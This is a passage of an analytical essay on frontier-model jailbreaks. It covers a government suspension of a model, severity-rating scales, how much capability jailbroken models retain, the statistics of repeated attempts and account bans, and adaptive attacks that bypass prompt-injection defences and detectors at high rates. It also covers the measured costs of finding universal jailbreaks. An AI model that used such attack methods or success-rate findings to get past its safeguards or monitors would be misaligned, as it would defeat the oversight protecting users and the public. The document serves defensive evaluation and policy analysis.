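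Security researchers also organised against the order. According to its *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village helped draft an open letter of 14 June asking the government to reconsider and adopt a more transparent process. The group still supports a nation's right to regulate its AI companies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment gives some support to the original launch, but strong safeguards can still contain a serious gap.

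Lawyers mostly disagreed about the method. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that access to a model counts as an export. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a user who receives a model's answers does not receive the model. Future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone is not a release.

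R Street, a think tank, objected that export controls rely on physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers, which software lacks. This is a persuasive argument against using export controls to restrict a model. A rule based on nationality also does nothing to stop American criminals, and this one shut out foreign defenders. But these objections do not settle whether some other restriction was justified.

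The episode also gave customers abroad a reason to prefer open-weight models, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on their own computers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the suspension prompted discussion of open source and national control over AI. Forcing one hosted model offline could therefore push some users towards models with fewer safeguards.

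Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House later announced a framework for evaluating leading models but did not publish it. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot predict which jailbreak would lead to another suspension.

### How severe is a particular jailbreak?

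A government that wants to block dangerous releases without blocking all of them has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Anthropic bases the level on four scores, which it calls axes:

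| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
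| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers cannot lower that level, but they may raise it, for example when the developer has no quick remedy or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. Unreliable output reduces the capability gain, because an attacker who must pick the few correct answers out of many wrong ones still needs expertise.

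If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a CJS-4 example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into a great many systems. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today gives the attacker no capability gain, since every scanner detects it.

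By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. The report was alarming because the technique was easy, but that ease would not affect the rating. A government official might reasonably ask for a second rating of what the technique could do on harder targets.

#### A baseline that rises with the weakest model

The scale sensibly measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. But those tools include other companies' models, so poor safeguards at one company can lower the severity rating of a jailbreak at another. FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If either model can already produce a given attack, a jailbreak that gets the same attack from Fable 5 adds little.

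That conclusion may be correct for each company separately but bad for everyone if all companies act on it. Each developer could excuse the gaps in its own defences by pointing to gaps in others', and attackers would still have several easy routes. A minimum standard for all developers would address this better than a severity score for one jailbreak.

The scale also leaves out where the model is running. *Resilient Cyber* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Its article compares Anthropic's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, security teams used those scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak score could mislead in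 the same way.

#### Who should do the rating

A company has an interest in rating a jailbreak of its own model as minor. Resilient Cyber favours handing the severity scale to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Its author helped found OWASP's competing project on scoring AI vulnerabilities, but the point about conflicts of interest is sound.

Researchers who report jailbreaks have met this problem. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to its reports but dispute their severity. Developers also decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. A shared severity scale could narrow these disputes, provided someone other than the developer can apply it.

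In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system of its own. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A shared system would at least let companies compare findings in the same terms, but it would not make the raters independent, since the Forum's members are the companies whose models people jailbreak.

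### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Jailbreaks can make a model less competent, and defenders have taken some comfort from this. Researchers call the loss the jailbreak tax. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4, one attack cut the model's score by more than half. If every jailbreak did this much damage, attackers who got past the safeguards would often end up with a poor assistant.

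Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether jailbreaks still make models less capable. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and professional testers, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text in a code. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks on biology and other sciences. These questions required knowledge and reasoning similar to what a weapons project would need.

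A real attacker would look for the best way to use a jailbreak. The researchers therefore tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the highest score for every jailbreak on each benchmark. They then calculated the share of the model's normal accuracy that it had lost:

jailbreak tax = 1 − accuracy with jailbreak ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 64.6% of one set of science questions without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average when jailbroken. Its tax was 1 − 39.1 ÷ 64.6, or 39.5%. The table compares this small model with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, at Opus's maximum thinking effort.

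| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

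Averaged over the five benchmarks, the jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of the loss for Opus came from the cloning questions, and its average tax on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, Opus scored higher on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, did without a jailbreak.

Stronger models lose less ability when jailbroken, partly because they are better at reading disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that defeated Haiku 4.5, and successful decoding correlated with correct answers. Models usually lost more ability with longer jailbreaks and on questions that needed more reasoning, although five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern for reasoning.

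#### The attacks that matter most

The average over 28 jailbreaks can mislead because production classifiers already stop most of them, and an attacker cares about the ones that get through. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured how often each jailbreak evaded Anthropic's biology classifier on 25 harmful requests.

One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model, and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the reduction was 2%. The attacker did not need access to the model's weights. Some of the complicated codes evaded the classifier on 52% to 92% of requests, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

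The researchers checked 135 variants of the automated attack and did not find that those better at evading the classifier did more damage to the model's abilities. They conclude that a developer arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

A small loss per answer can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each with one attempt, and the jailbreak lowers the chance of success at every step by the same share. If that share is 33.1%, the chance of finishing the task falls by about 98%. At 7.7% it falls by 55%, and at 2% by 18%. A jailbroken weak model is therefore almost useless for such a task, while a strong model under the best attack keeps most of its usefulness. Retries would further improve the attacker's chances.

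#### Agents may lose more

Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce the performance of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so some attacks barely affected the agent.

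This result is hard to interpret. The agent's work was supposed to stay disguised throughout, but between a quarter and three quarters of it appeared in plain text, where a real monitor could have caught it. The agent might have lost more ability if all its work had been disguised. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a jailbreak designed for agents might reduce the agent's ability less.

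The study is also limited because it tested only Claude models and used harmless exam questions rather than tasks from a weapons project. Those models are older than Fable 5, which has stronger classifiers. But newer models should be better at working through a disguise, and the trend in the study favours attackers.

### Measuring what attackers gain

Knowing how much ability survives a jailbreak does not tell us how much the jailbreak helps someone who could use a different model. For that, testers need to compare the jailbroken model both with the same model free of safeguards and with the best alternative an attacker could get. One possible measure is

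share of the advantage unlocked = (jailbroken model − alternative) ÷ (unguarded model − alternative)

where each term is a success rate on the same tasks. In Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, the success rates were 88.4% for the unguarded model behind Fable 5 and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that let Fable 5 succeed in 8.8% of trials would unlock none of the advantage. One that raised its success rate to 48.6% would unlock half.

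Applying the measure to the Amazon technique would have addressed the dispute directly. Testers could have tried the technique on difficult vulnerabilities that were not yet public and that weaker models could not find. If Fable 5 had done no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's claim would have been much stronger. If Fable 5 had come close to Mythos 5, the government would have had a good reason to act, even though the original demonstration was trivial. An independent tester would have had to run the comparison privately and report any real flaws to the software's maintainers.

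Testing the risk of biological misuse also requires trials with people, because a correct answer is only useful if someone can carry it out. Researchers could give people of similar skill a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and randomly assign each person a jailbroken model, a weaker model without safeguards or an ordinary search engine. Comparing how many people in each group complete the task would show how much the jailbreak helps. Novices and trained biologists would need separate trials, since a model may give a novice instructions they cannot follow but save an expert months of work.

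These results would soon go out of date, for the same reason that Log4Shell's score falls to zero. A new open-weight model can raise the baseline as soon as it is released. A developer that withholds a model because of such a trial should therefore repeat the comparison as the alternatives improve, and release the model once jailbreaking it would give attackers little they can't get elsewhere.

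## How small failure rates grow with repeated attempts

A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts stops nearly everyone who tries once. Determined attackers will try again, and the four views differ on whether a low failure rate protects against them.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

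chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 0.693 ÷ p attempts, or 693 in this case. Safety training usually leaves p above zero, so an attacker who keeps trying should eventually succeed.

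Reducing p still helps defenders, because under this formula cutting it tenfold means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture model, however, the attacker needed only ten more sentences when the language model was made a thousand times safer.

### Why the average failure rate can mislead

The formula holds only if every request is equally hard to jailbreak. If instead 1% of harmful requests succeeded on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeeded, the average success rate would still be 0.1% per attempt, but 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed for only 1% of requests.

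Success rates probably vary more smoothly across real requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of unknown success rates across requests with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities. The last column of the table uses one such curve (parameters 0.1 and 99.9), in which most requests are very hard and a few are fairly easy. All three columns have the same average success rate of 0.1% per attempt.

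| Attempts at each request | Broken if all are equally hard | Broken if 1% are weak and 99% never fail | Broken if difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 21% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 37% |

Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, so the requests that remain are harder than average. If attempts are independent, the simple formula with an average rate therefore gives an upper bound, and any variation between requests makes the actual result lower.

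This variation helps against an attacker who needs one particular answer, but not against one who would accept any harmful answer. If the second attacker picks 1,000 requests at random and tries each once, the chance of at least one success is 63% in all three columns.

### What counts as another attempt

Sending the same prompt twice to a model that always gives the same answer counts as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count as different only if the prompt, the model or its defence varies at random.

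The paper also gives an exact way to estimate success within N attempts from a larger stored sample. If a tester has recorded M attempts at a request and k of them succeeded, the chance that N attempts drawn from that record include a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) ÷ C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 recorded attempts, the chance for ten attempts is 19%. The tester averages this over all requests. The method avoids the assumption that every request has the same rate, but it cannot look beyond the M attempts on record.

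Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as successes, there is a 63% chance that it will mark at least one of 200 harmless answers as a success. Such errors could have affected the experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same requests to Llama 2-7B. They do not determine whether the extra successes came from harmful behaviour that safety training had made rare or from incoherent answers that the judge misclassified. Their informal manual review found success on 42% of requests, close to the judge model's 50%, so most of the effect was probably real.

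### The power law for repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that consists of repeated attempts. The attacker resends a harmful request with random variations until one version works, and needs to see only the model's responses. Each attempt is one varied prompt and one response.

The researchers found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the request. Language models could not tell successful versions from failed ones either. The attacks seem to have worked largely by chance, so it is hard for a defender to learn much from blocking one successful version.

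Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests broken grew predictably with the number of attempts, following a power law. In a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts changes a measured quantity by the same factor. The smooth column in the table above shows how such a law can arise. Each individual request follows the simple formula, but after the first few hundred attempts, each tenfold increase leaves about four fifths of the remaining requests unbroken.

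A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), found no clean power law. It also found that a reported shift to exponential growth after enough attempts is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. If attacks have succeeded on 98 of 100 requests in a set, the last two each have a fixed success rate per attempt, so the chance that every further attempt fails shrinks exponentially. A larger set would contain still harder requests, so the slower growth could continue.

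The difference between exponential and power-law growth matters to a developer who tests with 1,000 attempts and wants to predict the results of 100,000. If growth is exponential, nearly every request will soon succeed, while under a power law many can keep failing for a long time. A curve fitted to one small set of requests from 2024 is weak evidence for either prediction about a current model.

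### Forecasting rare failures at deployment

A developer also has to worry about many users who each try a few times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a test with hundreds of queries could predict the failures that appear among tens of thousands of queries. In their main experiments, each attempt is a new query with one response, rather than another try at the same query.

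They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that fails in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 0.5%, and a single response would usually hide this. If the n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk. Jones and colleagues therefore studied how the highest probability, p, grows with the number of queries. They found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. In the following invented example, it halves each time.

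| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that the worst query works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once might well see no failure, but among 100,000 users, somebody would have a prompt that works on nearly a third of attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

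Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average miss was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The lower rate is useful because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

These experiments used Claude models from 2024. Most measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many wordings. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

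The main limitation of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. They did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal. The forecasts suit ordinary traffic and people who reuse familiar tricks better than a skilled attacker. The largest forecast also covered only a thousand times as many queries as the test, while leading models receive billions of queries.

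### Success by number of attempts on recent models

The best recent figures come from tests of prompt injection, so they show the effect of repeated attempts but not how often jailbreaks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The last figure would have been 99% if every target had been equally hard to attack.

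Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 2026, reports several such tests, in which an attempt means different things:

- In Gray Swan's benchmark, an attempt is one of 1,804 recorded attacks that had worked well across several models. They come from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe.
- In the coding and computer-use tests, an attempt is one attack by Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models.
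- In the browser test, an attempt is an attack that professional testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

The table compares the results with the simple formula. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from VentureBeat's report on that model's system card. All rows except the first are for models without Anthropic's extra filters against prompt injection.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success after all attempts | Prediction if all targets were equally hard |
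|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 67.5% | 99.6% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% | 45% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 9.1% | 23% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 14.3% | 13% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

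In the first five rows, repeated attempts raised the success rate much less than the formula predicts, as expected if some targets are far harder than others. In the browser test, for example, all 29 successes occurred in 10 of the 110 scenarios, where 29% of attempts worked. The 1,000 attempts in the other 100 scenarios all failed. When Anthropic turned on its full set of browser safeguards, no attempt succeeded.

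The last two rows match the formula, but they are based on only two and five successes, respectively. When each broken target has only one recorded success, the estimated curve is a straight line whatever the true rates are. Fifteen attempts are also too few to show whether the benchmark curve would bend later. Fable 5.1 is clearly more resistant than Opus 5, which failed in 4.8% of cases within 15 attempts, but we cannot tell from these data how often attacks would succeed within a thousand attempts.

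The computer-use result also shows why it matters whether failures are counted per attempt or per scenario. Only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they broke 2 of the 14 scenarios. The per-attempt rate offers little reassurance to a company whose product resembles one of those two.

#### Better attempts as well as more attempts

All these calculations keep the attacker's skill fixed. Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade, with longer training on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Its success rate per attempt against Sonnet 5 was 19.47% instead of 0.3%, and it broke 36 scenarios instead of 7. The old version might never have broken that many, even with more attempts.

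Anthropic regards the new test as very permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually do not know the target system so well. Still, the jump shows that a curve measured with one attacker does not reliably predict a better attacker's results. The simple formula gives an upper limit for independent attempts at a fixed level of skill, and an attacker who learns can exceed it.

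Evidence on jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 is less detailed. Gray Swan's attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 chat requests, both on subjects with legitimate uses. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although in four sessions the testers obtained one with a weaker model's help. These totals are encouraging, but we cannot tell from them how success rose with repeated attempts.

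In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rises with the number of attempts, but OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra included Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports.

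### The race between a success and a ban

Attackers rarely get unlimited attempts from one account. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that, after each failure, the provider bans the account with probability d. Let W be the chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, escapes the ban and faces the same situation again:

W = p + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × W

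Solving for W gives

W = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

At p = 0.1% and d = 5%, an account lasts about 20 attempts on average, and W is about 2%. An attacker who had a 63% chance of success with 1,000 unrestricted attempts is therefore unlikely to succeed with one account. But if the attacker can open 100 fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − W)¹⁰⁰, or about 86%.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | Success with 100 accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
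|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 86% | 51 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 39% | 201 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% | 501 |

Bans do not change the average number of attempts needed, which is 1 ÷ p, or 1,000 here. They change how many identities the attacker has to use up. When p is small, the average spending on accounts is roughly

cost of one account × d ÷ p

If a new account costs $1, the attacker spends about $51 on accounts to succeed. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $200 to fake or buy, that rises to about $10,000. The attempts themselves are cheap by comparison. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 1,000 attempts, each with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would cost $48.

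This spending roughly doubles if the provider catches attackers twice as often, if accounts become twice as expensive, or if attempts succeed half as often. Detection and high account prices each add little without the other, because attackers can easily replace banned accounts if new ones are free, and can keep using an expensive account if nobody closes it. Linking accounts through payment details or devices helps with both, because the provider can then close many accounts with one ban.

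#### Limits of this protection

Bans work much less well against requests that the model refuses less reliably. If a request succeeds on 10% of attempts, an attacker facing the same 5% chance of a ban succeeds before losing the first account 69% of the time. The provider has to find and fix such weaknesses itself, since monitoring will often catch the attacker too late.

An attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak before the provider detects the failed attempts does not have to repeat the search. Someone who copies a published jailbreak may succeed on the first try, leaving no series of failures for the provider to notice.

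Aggressive bans also harm honest users. If a security researcher's legitimate requests trigger a classifier 20 times and each block carries a 5% chance of a ban, the researcher has a 64% chance of losing the account. Providers therefore need to look at patterns of behaviour before they close an account, which gives attackers more attempts.

A provider can respond to suspicion without banning the account. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts. Stricter refusals lower p as suspicious attempts accumulate. They may also waste more of the attacker's time than a ban would, because the attacker gets no signal to open a new account.

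### Data that would settle how fast risk grows

Testers could largely resolve the dispute about repeated attempts by recording the result of each attempt at each request. A test of 500 harmful requests, with 1,000 varied attempts at each, would easily distinguish a model whose defences fail on 0.1% of attempts at every request from one whose failures all come from a few requests. In the examples above, at least one attempt would succeed for 63% of the requests on the first model and 1% on the second.

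Testers would need to include the production classifiers, have people check a sample of the successes, and repeat the experiment with an attacker that learns from its failures. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates at several numbers of attempts, which would let outsiders compare the curves.

Tests of this size are feasible. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree, which should reduce the false successes that build up over many attempts. Testers could also save money by dropping the requests that look hardest early on, as Jones and colleagues suggest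 for forecasts that depend only on the most vulnerable queries.

Only the providers can supply the numbers needed to judge how well bans stop attackers before they succeed. They would have to report how many failed attempts an attacker typically makes before losing an account, how often the same person returns with another one, and how many honest users they ban by mistake. Paid testers with ordinary accounts could measure the number of failed attempts before a ban, if the staff who monitor accounts did not know which ones belonged to the testers.

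## Whether attacking costs less than defending

Bans and expensive accounts protect a model by making it more expensive to search for a jailbreak. Whether a developer can stay ahead this way depends on how much each improvement costs the developer and how much it adds to the attacker's costs. With passwords, a little effort by the defender creates far more work for the attacker, because one more random character takes a second to type and multiplies the number of guesses needed by about 94. No known safeguard against jailbreaks gives the defender nearly as large an advantage, but for the same spending, some add much more to the attacker's costs than others.

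### The advantage of moving second

A developer has to choose its safeguards before an attack arrives, and they must cope with every input anyone might send. The attacker acts afterwards, can study how the safeguards respond, and needs only one input that works. If B is the attacker's budget, the developer is looking for the defence D that achieves

min over defences D of (max over attacks a costing at most B of harm(a, D))

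The maximum is inside the brackets because the attacker chooses once D is in place.

Suppose there are 100 ways to disguise a harmful request, and a filter recognises 99 of them. An attacker who picks a disguise at random succeeds 1% of the time, but one who knows which disguise the filter misses succeeds every time. An attacker who can test the filter will find that disguise after about 50 tries on average. Testing with a fixed list of old attacks resembles picking at random. An adaptive evaluation, which tailors its attacks to the defence, comes closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

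The formula describes a single round, but a company that hosts its own model can respond after an attack. It sees everyone's traffic, while attackers see only the replies to their own requests, so it may detect an attacker from those 50 tries. It can fix the weakness on its own servers, which protects against every attacker at once. It also controls who has access. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these advantages for every copy that people download.

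Repairs affect the price of an attack because they limit how long a jailbreak stays useful:

cost per harmful answer = cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ answers obtained before the repair + cost of one query

If finding a jailbreak costs an attacker $14,000 and the company fixes the gap after the attacker has obtained ten answers, each answer costs about $1,400. If the company fixes it after 10,000 answers, each costs about $1.40 plus the price of the query.

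### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned the value of adaptive evaluation from work on image classifiers. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it, and many research groups proposed defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. Adding a detector for altered images failed because an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector together. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the model during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used.

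Attacks on image classifiers took little effort because simple algorithms found them more reliably than people could. Attacks on language models are harder to find automatically, since changing one word can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known automated attack sends the model about 256,000 queries to adjust a passage of 20 tokens, yet skilled people routinely do better.

Strong tests of language models take a lot of computing or expert time. According to Nasr and colleagues, many researchers avoided this by testing their defences on old jailbreak prompts, or by running a standard automated attack with little computing power. They often reported attack success rates near zero.

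### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 of these defences. For each defence, they chose from four kinds of attack the one they thought most likely to work. One kind used the target model's internal calculations, one trained a language model to write attacks, one searched by automated trial and error, and one relied on more than 500 people in an online competition. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

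The table gives the highest reported success rate of an automated attack, measured as the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
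| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relies on a hidden check, and the attack bypassed it every time. Several of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

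Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against MELON, the automated search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors in all of them. The human result counts a scenario as broken if any competitor broke it, so it measures the group's combined success rather than one participant's chances. It is still the relevant figure for a public product that thousands of people may attack.

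These results are strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to the success rate of new ones. They are much weaker evidence about cost, because Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They write that they did not set out to study "how hard it is to break any particular defense". Security researchers commonly make this assumption with good reason, because a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors does not protect as cryptography does. But the results count a successful attack the same way whether it costs $10 or $100,000.

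Commercial chat products also differ from what Nasr and colleagues tested. Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, and most of the others target prompt injection. The automated search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which companies usually hide. The researchers tested each defence in isolation, while a company can also watch for repeated attempts and close accounts. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

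### What FAR.AI's prices measure

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a price for attacks, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how the organisation calculated it. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

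To save money, they tested each combination in stages, separately for every model and domain:

1. They tried it on 8 requests and dropped it unless it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, with the same threshold.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
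|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

For the two weaker models, the expert's combinations were far more likely than random ones to be universal jailbreaks. About 6% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An attacker who already knows what tends to work could therefore pay much less than the listed price.

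Each listed price is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, but the technical report does not support this. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

#### How firm the prices are

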